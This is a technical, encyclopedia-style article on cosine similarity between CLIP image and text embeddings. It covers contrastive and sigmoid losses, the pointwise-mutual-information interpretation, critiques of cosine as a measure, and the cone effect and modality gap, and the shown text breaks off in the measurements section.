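# Cosine similarity between image and text embeddings, and its averages over groups of neurons

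## The score and the objects it compares

Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Machine-learning researchers mostly apply it to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces from its inputs. To compare an image with a sentence this way, they need a model that embeds both in the same space. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Engineers use the score to search and sort pictures. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use it to attach words to the individual units of a vision network.

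### From two encoders to one number

CLIP contains two separate networks, an image encoder that takes in pixels and a text encoder that takes in a string of words. Each ends with a linear projection, which multiplies by a learned matrix so that both outputs, called embeddings, have the same number of entries (512 in one widely used version). CLIP then normalises each embedding by dividing it by its length.

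Write $v$ for an image embedding, $t$ for a text embedding, and put a hat on a vector once it has length 1. The image-text cosine is

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}=\hat v\cdot\hat t .$$

The dot product $v\cdot t$ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The length $\lVert v\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The dot product also equals $\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. When both lengths are 1, the dot product equals $\cos\theta$, which is why writers on CLIP use "dot product" and "cosine" interchangeably.

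As a three-dimensional example, suppose the image embedding is (2, 1, 2), with length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and the text embedding is (0, 3, 4), with length 5. Their dot product is 0 + 3 + 8 = 11, so the cosine is 11/15, or about 0.73, and the angle is about 43 degrees. Normalising first gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is also 0.73. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

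Doubling the image embedding to (4, 2, 4) raises the dot product to 22 and the embedding's length to 6, but the cosine stays at 11/15. Normalisation discards length, which seems harmless when matching pictures to captions. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) reports a test on MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, in which CLIP had to pick out the right photograph for each caption. It ranked the right one first for 30.5% of captions with the cosine and for 25.8% with the raw dot product. The formula suggests that the raw product does worse because a longer image embedding scores higher with every caption with which it has a positive cosine, whether or not the caption is its own. CLIP normalises its vectors in training as well as in use, so it was never trained to use length for matching.

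An embedding's length can still hold other kinds of information. Earlier work had estimated image quality from an image's cosines with captions such as "a good photo" and "a bad photo". In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that photographs human raters placed far apart often had nearly the same cosines, while the length of the unnormalised embedding rose with the ratings. The length also varied with what the picture showed, so they transformed the embedding's entries before combining them with the cosine score. On KonIQ, a set of photographs with real-world defects, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.68 to 0.76. This gain is weaker evidence about length than it looks, because the printed formula divides the entries by their standard deviation, which cancels the overall length if done image by image.

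### Contrastive training and classification by caption

CLIP's encoders learned from hundreds of millions of images that came with text, processed in batches. A batch of three photographs and their three captions has nine possible pairings, three genuine and six wrong. Each training step adjusts both encoders to raise the cosines of the genuine pairings and lower those of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion wrong pairings.

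In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) write the training loss for one image as the sum of an attraction term, which pulls the image towards its own caption, and a repulsion term, which pushes it away from the captions in the batch. A pair therefore counts as good only in comparison with the other pairings in the batch, which is why the loss is called "contrastive".

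The same contrast makes CLIP a classifier. To sort pictures into categories, one writes each category name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the captions, and assigns the picture to the caption with the highest image-text cosine. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training examples for the categories in question. For probabilities, one multiplies every cosine by a number $s$, the logit scale, and applies the softmax function:

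$$p_m=\frac{\exp(s\,\hat v\cdot\hat t_m)}{\sum_j \exp(s\,\hat v\cdot\hat t_j)} .$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability of caption $m$, and the sum runs over all captions on the list. Some writers divide by a temperature, $1/s$, instead of multiplying by $s$. CLIP learns $s$ during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100.

The probabilities depend strongly on the scale $s$. In an invented example, a photograph has cosines of 0.27 with the caption for "dog", 0.24 with "wolf" and 0.20 with "cat". At $s=100$ the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.1%, while at $s=10$ they are 45%, 33% and 22%. At the higher setting, a gap of only 0.03 between two cosines, on a range from −1 to 1, makes "dog" about 20 times as probable as "wolf". The probabilities also depend on which captions are included. If "dog" is removed, the probability of "wolf" at $s=100$ rises to 98%, although its cosine with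 the photograph is unchanged.

### Neurons, probe images and concepts

Interpretability research adds another network, the one under study, which may or may not be CLIP's own image encoder. A neuron is one unit of that network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. In convolutional networks, which are common in vision, researchers usually treat a whole channel as the neuron. A channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, so they have to reduce the grid to a single value. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for naming neurons automatically, takes the mean.

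To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the network on a collection of pictures, called the probe set, and record the neuron's activation on each. The pictures with the highest activations are its top-activating images. OpenAI did this with CLIP itself in 2021 and found, among others, a "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to pictures of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character in costume or in a drawing.

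A person can look at such pictures and think of a name, but an automatic method needs a concept set, a list of words or phrases to choose from. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use the 20,000 most common English words. Nobody has to annotate the probe images with these words, because CLIP gives an image-text cosine for every image with every word. In their main experiments, the network under study is an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, and CLIP is used only to match images with words. Labelling methods differ in how they combine the cosines.

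Neurons and concepts don't always match one to one. OpenAI found that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco but found no "San Francisco" neuron, and suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated arrangement. A single neuron can also fire for unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to convert a layer's activations into a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the activations from that list. The list is usually longer than the original set of activations. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers can study and label it as they would a neuron, in the hope that it stands for just one thing.

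### Four quantities called cosine similarity

Papers apply the same cosine formula to different kinds of vectors, so readers can't tell from the score's name alone what was compared. *ASCIIBench* (2025), a test of how language models handle pictures made of typed characters, uses "CLIP cosine similarity" to compare two images rather than an image and a text. Oikarinen and Weng use "CLIP cos" to compare two texts, and in the same paper they also take a cosine between vectors that are not embeddings.

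| Name | Formula | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) image-text cosine | $\hat v_i\cdot\hat t_m$ | embeddings of image $i$ and text $m$ | a photograph of a beach against "a photo of a beach" |
| (b) activation-concept cosine | $\hat a_k\cdot\hat c_m$ | activations of neuron $k$ and scores of concept $m$, both over the same probe images | a neuron's responses to six animal pictures against the scores of "dog" for those six |
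| (c) text-text cosine | $\hat t_m\cdot\hat t_n$ | embeddings of two texts | the label "seal" against the correct answer "sea lion" |
| (d) image-image cosine | $\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j$ | embeddings of two images | one photograph of a koala against another |

The activation-concept cosine differs from the others because its vectors have one entry per probe image, so their dimension depends on the probe set rather than the embedding. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example in which the probe images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron responds only to pets, so its activations are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept "pet" has the same vector and gets a cosine of 1. "Dog", with (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), gets 2/√6, or 0.82. "Animal" is true of all six images and gets 0.71, and "cat" gets 0.58.

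If the neuron has a resting level that raises every activation by 1, its activations become (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1). It still distinguishes pets from other animals just as well, but the cosine for "pet" falls to 0.89 while the cosine for "animal" rises to 0.95, the highest score. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's average activation in this way. Pearson correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts each vector's mean before taking the cosine, so the correlation with "pet" is 1 in both cases.

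CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP's image-text products as its concept scores. Oikarinen and Weng arrange them in a matrix with a row for each probe image and a column for each concept, and each column serves as the vector $c_m$. The activation-concept cosine (b) can therefore be computed from thousands of image-text cosines, but it doesn't depend on their overall scale, so halving every entry in a column would leave it unchanged. A high value of (b) means that the concept's scores rise and fall roughly in proportion to the neuron's activations, which can happen even if no single image matches the word well.

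The text-text cosine is used to grade a label after a method has chosen it. Each neuron in the final layer of a classifier stands for a named class, so Oikarinen and Weng measure how close their label is to the class name. The grade depends heavily on the text encoder. One set of CLIP-Dissect labels scores 0.79 with CLIP's text encoder and 0.53 with mpnet, an encoder built for sentences. The encoder can also change which method ranks higher. MILAN scores above Network Dissection with CLIP (0.708 to 0.693) but below it with mpnet (0.279 to 0.295). Neurons in the middle of a network have no class name, so some researchers instead use a description written by people who have looked at the top-activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that this is reliable because it assumes each neuron has one correct description, which may not be true of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things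 or to a graphical pattern without a name.

The image-image cosine involves no text. Pach and colleagues use it to judge whether the images that activate a neuron belong together. They average the cosine over all pairs of probe images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly. To test the score, they showed people two sets of images and asked which was more clearly about a single thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, barely better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

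Pach and colleagues computed these values with DINOv2, an image-only encoder, and another encoder would have given different ones. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2, another vision-language model, and 0.07 in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They attributed the high averages to anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow part of the space. An average image-image cosine of 0.5 is therefore ordinary for a set of pictures in CLIP but would indicate unusually similar pictures in DINOv3. Even within CLIP, values for (d) and (a) cannot be compared directly, because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, a separation called the modality gap.

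## Theory: what training makes one cosine mean

CLIP training only compares pairings within a batch. It sets no target cosine for a matching pair, so one has to work out from the loss what a given cosine means.

### The loss in symbols

Take a batch of $N$ pairs in which image $i$ has the normalised embedding $\hat v_i$ and its caption has $\hat t_i$. With $s$ as the logit scale, CLIP's loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s\,\hat v_i\cdot\hat t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,\hat v_i\cdot\hat t_j}}+\ln\frac{e^{s\,\hat v_i\cdot\hat t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,\hat v_j\cdot\hat t_i}}\right].$$

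The left-hand fraction is the softmax probability of caption $i$ among all the captions in the batch, given image $i$. The right-hand fraction is the probability of image $i$ among all the images, given caption $i$. Each logarithm is 0 when the genuine partner has probability 1, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. Random guessing in a batch of 32,768 pairs gives a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Each half of the formula is called the InfoNCE loss, and the two halves together are called the symmetric InfoNCE loss.

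*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives an initial temperature $1/s$ of 0.07, so $s$ started at about 14. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) gives a final temperature of 0.01, so $s$ finished at its cap of 100.

### The ideal solution

The left-hand half of the loss amounts to a multiple-choice question. The model is given an image $x$ and a shuffled list containing the image's caption and $N-1$ captions drawn at random from the training data. It has to identify which caption came with the image.

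Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of drawing image $x$ with caption $y$, $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ the probabilities of drawing each at all, and $p(y\mid x)$ the probability of caption $y$ given image $x$. The genuine caption comes from $p(y\mid x)$ and the others come from $p(y)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $k$ on the list is the genuine one is

$$P(k)=\frac{p(y_k\mid x)/p(y_k)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)} .$$

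The average loss is lowest when the model's softmax probabilities equal these true probabilities. Write $g(x,y)$ for the scaled cosine $s\,\hat v\cdot\hat t$. The two sets of probabilities agree if $e^{g(x,y)}$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, and the factor of proportionality can differ from image to image, because it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Since $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$ equals $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$, taking logarithms gives

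$$g(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c(x).$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. A PMI of 0 means they occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they do so less often. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives this solution, including the extra term in $x$, for InfoNCE in one direction.

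The right-hand half of CLIP's loss asks which image belongs to a given caption. The same steps lead to the PMI plus some $d(y)$ that depends only on the caption. One score can satisfy both halves only if $c(x)=d(y)$ for every image and every caption, which forces them all to equal a single number, $\Gamma$:

$$s\,\hat v\cdot\hat t=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\Gamma .$$

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states the result in this form. It also proves that, with the optimal similarity, a linear classifier would perform nearly as well as the best possible classifier of any kind, which helps explain why such a loss produces useful embeddings.

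In an invented example, 1% of all training images have the caption "a dog" and 0.01% have "a beagle". Among images like one particular photograph of a beagle, 40% have "a dog" and 20% have "a beagle". "A dog" is therefore 40 times as common among these images as among all images, a PMI of 3.7, while "a beagle" is 2,000 times as common, a PMI of 7.6. Because PMI divides by $p(y)$, which favours specific captions over common ones, the ideal cosine at $s=100$ is 0.039 higher for "a beagle", even though "a dog" is equally true and twice as common among such images.

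The derivation assumes unlimited training data and encoders flexible enough to produce any table of scores. It also assumes that the "wrong" captions are independent random draws. Some of these may happen to suit the image, and Bayes' rule then assigns them an appropriate share of the probability. The ideal solution does not depend on the batch size. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) sets up the problem for any list of two or more candidates, and some analyses replace the batch with the whole population of mismatched pairs. With finite training, however, large batches help, because the model learns fine distinctions from captions that nearly fit an image, and these seldom appear in small batches.

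### Differences between cosines and the missing zero

Suppose an image has cosines of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22 with three captions. At a logit scale of 100, the softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0003. Subtracting 0.20 from every cosine leaves 0.10, 0.07 and 0.02 but does not change the probabilities. The loss depends only on such probabilities, so it is the same for both sets of cosines.

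Differences between cosines are meaningful under the ideal solution. At $s=100$, a gap of 0.03 is a PMI gap of 3, so the image is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely to occur with the first caption as with the second, after adjusting for how common each caption is. The gap of 0.08 between the first and third captions corresponds to a factor of about 3,000. If we instead compare two images with the same caption, the caption's frequency cancels, and the gap gives the ratio of the caption's probabilities under the two images. This comparison depends on the caption-to-image half of the loss, because the image-to-caption half alone would leave a separate offset $c(x)$ for each image.

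These factors depend on the logit scale, so cosine differences from two models are comparable only after each is multiplied by its own model's $s$.

A level is harder to interpret, because a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance has a cosine of $\Gamma/s$, and the loss doesn't fix $\Gamma$. Cosines must stay between −1 and 1, but a model can still shift nearly all of them in the same direction. Multiplying every embedding by $\sqrt{1-a}$ and appending an extra entry, $\sqrt a$, to each keeps all the lengths at 1 but changes every image-text cosine from $c$ to $(1-a)c+a$. With $a=0.2$, cosines of 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.44 and 0.28. If $s$ also rises from 80 to 100, all the softmax probabilities stay the same. Giving the extra entry a minus sign in the text embeddings yields 0.04 and −0.12 instead, again with the same probabilities.

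So a cosine of 0 or 0.3 has no special meaning. In trained CLIP models, even unrelated images and texts usually have a positive cosine. The construction also raises the cosine between any two images, so the level of an image-image cosine has no fixed meaning either.

An experiment by Fahim and colleagues shows that training can minimise the loss without merging the two encoders' embeddings. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and gave both encoders the same 2,048 photographs, so each matching pair consisted of the same photograph twice. They also shifted one set of embeddings so that the two sets started in the same place. Training reduced the loss from 4.83 to 0.00 and moved the centres of the two sets only slightly apart, yet a linear classifier could tell which encoder had produced an embedding with 100% accuracy.

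Temperature also affects the level. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, consider an image for which the model ranks some wrong caption first. At a low temperature, the image's loss is roughly the gap between the highest cosine and the genuine caption's cosine, divided by the temperature. If the genuine caption has a cosine of 0.25 and the wrong one has 0.27, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 2. Pulling all the image's cosines towards their mean until the gap is 0.01 halves that loss without correcting the ranking. Encoders that can't fit the data perfectly can therefore lower the loss by bringing their cosines closer together. Unlike the ideal solution, this changes the differences between cosines as well as their level.

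They tested the effect on handwritten digits by training two image encoders with the same architecture, data and starting weights but different temperatures. The training data were pairs of distorted copies of the same digit. At a temperature of 1, genuine pairs had cosines near 1 and other pairs averaged about 0. At 0.01, genuine pairs fell well short of 1 and the others stayed well above 0. Raising the temperature can make retrieval worse, though. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a temperature schedule that ended at 0.70 nearly closed the gap between images and texts, but the model ranked the right caption first for only 49.7% of the photographs, against 75.8% with a learned temperature starting at 0.01.

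PMI is also limited as a measure of matching because it depends on which texts people put beside which pictures, not on which texts are true. An accurate caption can have a low PMI if it describes something people rarely mention, such as the sky in a street photograph or the absence of elephants. A place name or a photographer's name may have a high PMI with a picture that doesn't literally show the place or the photographer.

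The relevant frequencies also depend on the training collection. For CLIP, OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, based on words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. Even an ideal CLIP's cosines would therefore reflect associations in this roughly balanced sample of the web. A model trained on another collection could give the same photograph and caption a different cosine without either model being wrong.

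### SigLIP and the learned bias

SigLIP (Sigmoid loss for Language-Image Pre-training) changes the question that the model has to answer. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the $N^2$ pairings in a batch as a separate yes-or-no decision. The model's probability that image $x$ and text $y$ are a genuine pair is

$$q(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s\,\hat v\cdot\hat t+b)}},$$

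where $b$ is a learned bias. The loss is the sum of $-\ln q$ over the genuine pairs and $-\ln(1-q)$ over the wrong ones, divided by $N$. Their main aim was efficiency, since no pairing needs the scores of the rest of the batch, but the change also gives the score a threshold. The probability passes 50% where the cosine equals $-b/s$. With invented values of $s=100$ and $b=-12$, the threshold is 0.12, and a cosine of 0.15 means a probability of 95% while 0.10 means 12%.

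Zhai and colleagues started training with $s=10$ and $b=-10$. Random embeddings have cosines near 0, so almost every pair began with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of being genuine. This is close to the proportion of genuine pairs in a large batch, which is 1 in $N$. Without this bias, the many wrong pairs would force large corrections at the start.

That proportion stays in the score after training. For this kind of yes-or-no loss, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the ideal solution as the PMI plus the log-odds of drawing a genuine pair. In a SigLIP batch there is one genuine pair for every $N-1$ wrong ones, so

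$$s\,\hat v\cdot\hat t+b=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)-\ln(N-1).$$

With 32,768 pairs in a batch, the last term is 10.4. An image and a text reach a probability of 50% only if they occur together about 32,767 times as often as they would by chance. This is the probability that the pair is the genuine one, if one genuine pair were mixed with 32,767 random ones, not the probability that the caption is true.

Using the score elsewhere requires adjusting for different odds of a match. If one candidate in ten on a search system's shortlist is a genuine match and the others resemble random pairs, the log-odds of a match rise from −10.4 to −2.2, so every logit increases by 8.2. A pair to which SigLIP gives 1% then has a probability of 97%. In practice, the other candidates are likely to resemble the right one, which would make the corrected probability too high.

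The bias doesn't fix the level of the cosine. If every cosine rose by 0.1 and $b$ fell by $0.1s$, the probabilities would be the same. Zero is therefore meaningful for $s\,\hat v\cdot\hat t+b$ but not for the raw cosine. Many applications don't use this meaningful zero. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users who classify images with SigLIP typically apply a softmax over the candidate classes. The bias is the same for every class, so it cancels.

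### The objection from matrix factorisation

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) is a well-known critique which argues that cosines between learned embeddings can be meaningless. It studies matrix factorisation, a method common in recommender systems. The method gives every user and every item an embedding and predicts a user's interest in an item from the unnormalised dot product of the two. Practitioners often then use the cosine between two items' embeddings to measure how similar the items are.

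Rescaling embeddings can change the cosine between two items without changing their predicted scores. For example, suppose a user has the embedding (2, 1) and two items have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first entry of every item by 3 and divide the first entry of every user by 3, the user becomes (2/3, 1) and the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predicted scores are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. Rescaling the second entry this way instead would make it −0.8.

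Multiplying the item embeddings by any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and the user embeddings by its inverse, doesn't change the predictions. Whether training allows this rescaling depends on the penalty that keeps the numbers small. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the two embedding matrices allows it. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, and another gives quite different values. A separate penalty on each matrix, similar to weight decay in deep learning, prevents the rescaling. But Steck and colleagues call it an open question whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of meaning.

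They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five groups, so they knew which items belonged together. With 50-dimensional embeddings, different rescalings of the same solution produced very different patterns of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers may have different penalties. One of their remedies is to train on the cosine directly.

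CLIP normalises its embeddings before computing the loss, so the image-text cosines are the model's predictions. Changing one relative to the others changes the loss. Bouhsine (2026) makes this argument at length in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* and names CLIP as an example. The paper also warns that normalising after training is too late, because the embeddings then carry whatever stretching the optimiser happened to produce.

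Bouhsine's proof needs a small correction. Bouhsine claims that no stretching of the axes can keep all the embeddings at length 1 unless some axes are unused. The embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are a counterexample. Multiplying their first entries by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. This is possible only because the two embeddings have the same squared entries. With many varied embeddings the exception disappears, so the conclusion holds for a model like CLIP.

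Training on normalised vectors prevents Steck's rescaling, which changes cosines relative to one another without changing the predictions. It does not remove the free constant, because adding the same amount to every image-text cosine leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged whether or not the vectors have length 1. Steck's critique also still applies to vectors from inside a network, where no loss was computed on a cosine. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) generalises the critique to any invertible linear change of coordinates, which preserves the information in the vectors but can change their cosines.

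### Limits of a single vector

The PMI result describes a model that can produce any table of scores. CLIP can't, because its scores come from dot products of vectors with a fixed number of entries, $d$. In a matrix of scores with a row for each image and a column for each text, the rank (the number of independent patterns needed to build the rows) can't exceed $d$, and the constant $\Gamma$ allows for one more. The review *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) reports that the fit therefore can't be exact once the PMI matrix has a rank above $d+1$, or 513 for a CLIP model with 512 dimensions. The fit also can't be exact for an image and a text that never occur together, because their PMI is minus infinity and the scaled cosine can't go below $-s$.

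Neither limit determines how large the error is. Later theoretical work has looked for more expressive similarity functions. *Weighted Point Set Embedding* replaces the single vector with a weighted set of points. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites a proof that PMI can be approximated arbitrarily closely, given assumptions about conditional independence and smoothness. Such a proof doesn't guarantee that a 512-dimensional model approximates PMI well on the captions that matter to its users.

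Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no space of unit vectors scored by cosine can handle basic content together with attribute binding (which object is red and which is black), spatial relations, or negation. They assume ideal encoders and a small world of clearly distinct objects, with no more objects than the space has dimensions.

Their argument starts with a picture of two objects, $x$ and $y$. It ought to score higher with the names of those objects than with the name of any other. Kang and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem, in which the picture's embedding $i(x,y)$ has the largest possible cosines with the embeddings of $x$ and $y$ and the smallest possible with those of everything else. If the embeddings of all the objects add up to roughly zero, the solution is the sum of the two, scaled to length 1:

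$$i(x,y)=\frac{i(x)+i(y)}{\lVert i(x)+i(y)\rVert}.$$

Next they represent a coloured object as the object's embedding plus a small step towards the text embedding of the colour. A car and a ball are about equally easy to associate with red or black, so the step is the same size for both. The embedding of a picture of a red car and a black ball is then, apart from scaling, car + red + ball + black. A black car and a red ball give the same sum, so every caption gets the same score with both pictures.

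For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues use three pictures. The first shares the objects' location with the second and their relation with the third, so its embedding should lean towards both. But in their construction the second and third lean in exactly opposite directions, so the first can't lean towards one without leaning away from the other. For negation, the ideal embedding of "not chair" is the reverse of the embedding of "chair". With $M$ evenly spread objects, "not chair" and "not penguin" have a cosine of $-1/(M-1)$, while "not chair" and "penguin" have $+1/(M-1)$. They consider this backwards, since many pictures show neither a chair nor a penguin.

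The additive picture of CLIP has some support. If the objects' embeddings are at right angles, the sum of $k$ of them has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, or 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found that, in MS-COCO photographs, the average cosine between a picture and the name of an object in it fell as the number of labelled objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about as low as the cosine between object names and images of random noise. We would also expect a fall from PMI, because a caption for a crowded scene is less likely to mention any one thing.

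The impossibility argument is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, no space can meet any two of the four requirements, but the proofs address only the conflicts between basic content and each of the other three. More importantly, the requirement about two objects is an inequality, while the optimisation problem imposes a much stricter condition. An encoder could add a small component that distinguishes "red car, black ball" from "black car, red ball", and give the matching caption the same component. The picture would still score highest with the names of its own objects, and the right caption would score higher than the wrong one.

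Kang and colleagues test random disturbances to their sums and find that the two pictures' embeddings still have a cosine of about 1. But random noise can't show what a deliberate component would do, and their condition requires only a cosine below 1. The spatial proof also depends on the optimisation that makes two pictures exact opposites, since a vector can have a positive cosine with two others that aren't exact opposites. For negation, the condition that fails is on the cosine between two texts, which CLIP's loss doesn't include. Kang and colleagues' construction does satisfy the corresponding condition on images and texts.

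The proofs therefore rule out only encoders that add up the parts of a scene, not every encoder that ends in a single vector. CLIP's known errors on word order and negation suggest that trained models often behave like the additive ones. One reason is the training loss. If the other captions in a batch rarely contain the same objects with their colours swapped, a model can identify the right caption by its parts alone, and learning how the parts fit together would barely lower the loss.

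## Measurements of trained models: crowded embeddings and the image-text gap

The loss does not fix the overall level of the cosine, so the score of an unrelated picture and caption has to be measured in each model. Unrelated pairs score well above 0, and two unrelated pictures usually score higher than a picture and its own caption.

### Crowding among embeddings of one kind

If embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, two random ones would have a cosine of about 0 on average. Work on language models first drew attention to how uneven real embeddings are. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between random pairs of words, using the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 produce for words in sentences. This average, the usual measure of anisotropy, was clearly positive in nearly every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6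 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose to nearly 1 in the last layer.

Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's baseline, the average cosine between random words, before interpreting any similarity in that layer. Suppose a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 with one another. If random words average 0, the word hardly changes with context, but if they average 0.99, the word's own vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words.

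The measure has a simple algebraic form. For $n$ vectors of length 1,

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j=\Big\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\hat v_i\Big\rVert^2=R^2 ,$$

where $R$, the length of the average vector, is called the mean resultant length. (The sum also pairs each vector with itself, which makes almost no difference when $n$ is large.) So the mean cosine of random pairs depends only on how far the average vector lies from the origin. *IsoScore* (2021) criticises the measure for this reason: subtracting the mean from any data brings the average cosine to about 0, however unevenly the points are spread around their centre. A few entries of the vectors can also produce most of the effect. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine into the contributions of the separate dimensions and found that a handful of them dominated it in language models.

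### The cone effect and the modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, made the same measurement on vision models, using 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. Random pairs of photographs had an average cosine of 0.47 in CLIP's image encoder, and random pairs of captions averaged 0.51 in its text encoder. In a ResNet trained only to classify images, the average was 0.56. Even the least similar pair in each set had a positive cosine. Liang and colleagues call this crowding the cone effect.

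Training doesn't cause the crowding. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine between two photographs was 0.99, higher than after training, and feeding the networks random noise also produced cones. The nonlinear steps between layers seem to be responsible. In small random networks without them, cosines stayed near 0, while just two layers with a sigmoid nonlinearity raised the average to 0.99. For the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with 0, Liang and colleagues prove that a wide random layer will very probably raise the cosine between two vectors of similar length. These findings weaken an older explanation from language research, that the crowding comes from the unequal frequencies of words.

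CLIP's embeddings aren't nearly identical, though the term "narrow cone" can suggest they are. Their average cosine is 0.47, so the average vector accounts for 47% of the squared length of an embedding. The other 53%, on average, distinguishes one photograph from another.

Images and texts also have different cones. Liang and colleagues measured the modality gap, which is the difference between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding, and found that it had a length of 0.82. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) reports that, before normalisation, image and text embeddings form two separate ellipsoids, each shifted away from the origin. These shifts produce the cones, and the difference between the two shifts produces the gap.

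Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the image-text gap in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, covering several sizes of CLIP and SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and an embedding's position along this direction was enough to tell whether it came from an image or a text.

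### Baseline and matched-pair cosines

Given the lengths of the two average vectors and the distance between them, we can calculate the baseline cosine for images and texts. Write $\mu_v$ for the average image embedding and $\mu_t$ for the average text embedding. The average cosine over all pairings is $\mu_v\cdot\mu_t$, and since $\lVert\mu_v-\mu_t\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_v\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_t\rVert^2-2\,\mu_v\cdot\mu_t$, the figures from Liang and colleagues give

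$$\mu_v\cdot\mu_t=\frac{0.47+0.51-0.82^2}{2}\approx 0.15 ,$$

provided that all three describe the same embeddings. For matched pairs, *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average of 30.48 on MS-COCO after dividing the cosine by the temperature. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, that is a cosine of about 0.30.

Restrepo and colleagues report $R$ for images and texts in several models. Squaring $R$ gives the average cosine of random pairs, and every value in their rows of the table is such a square.

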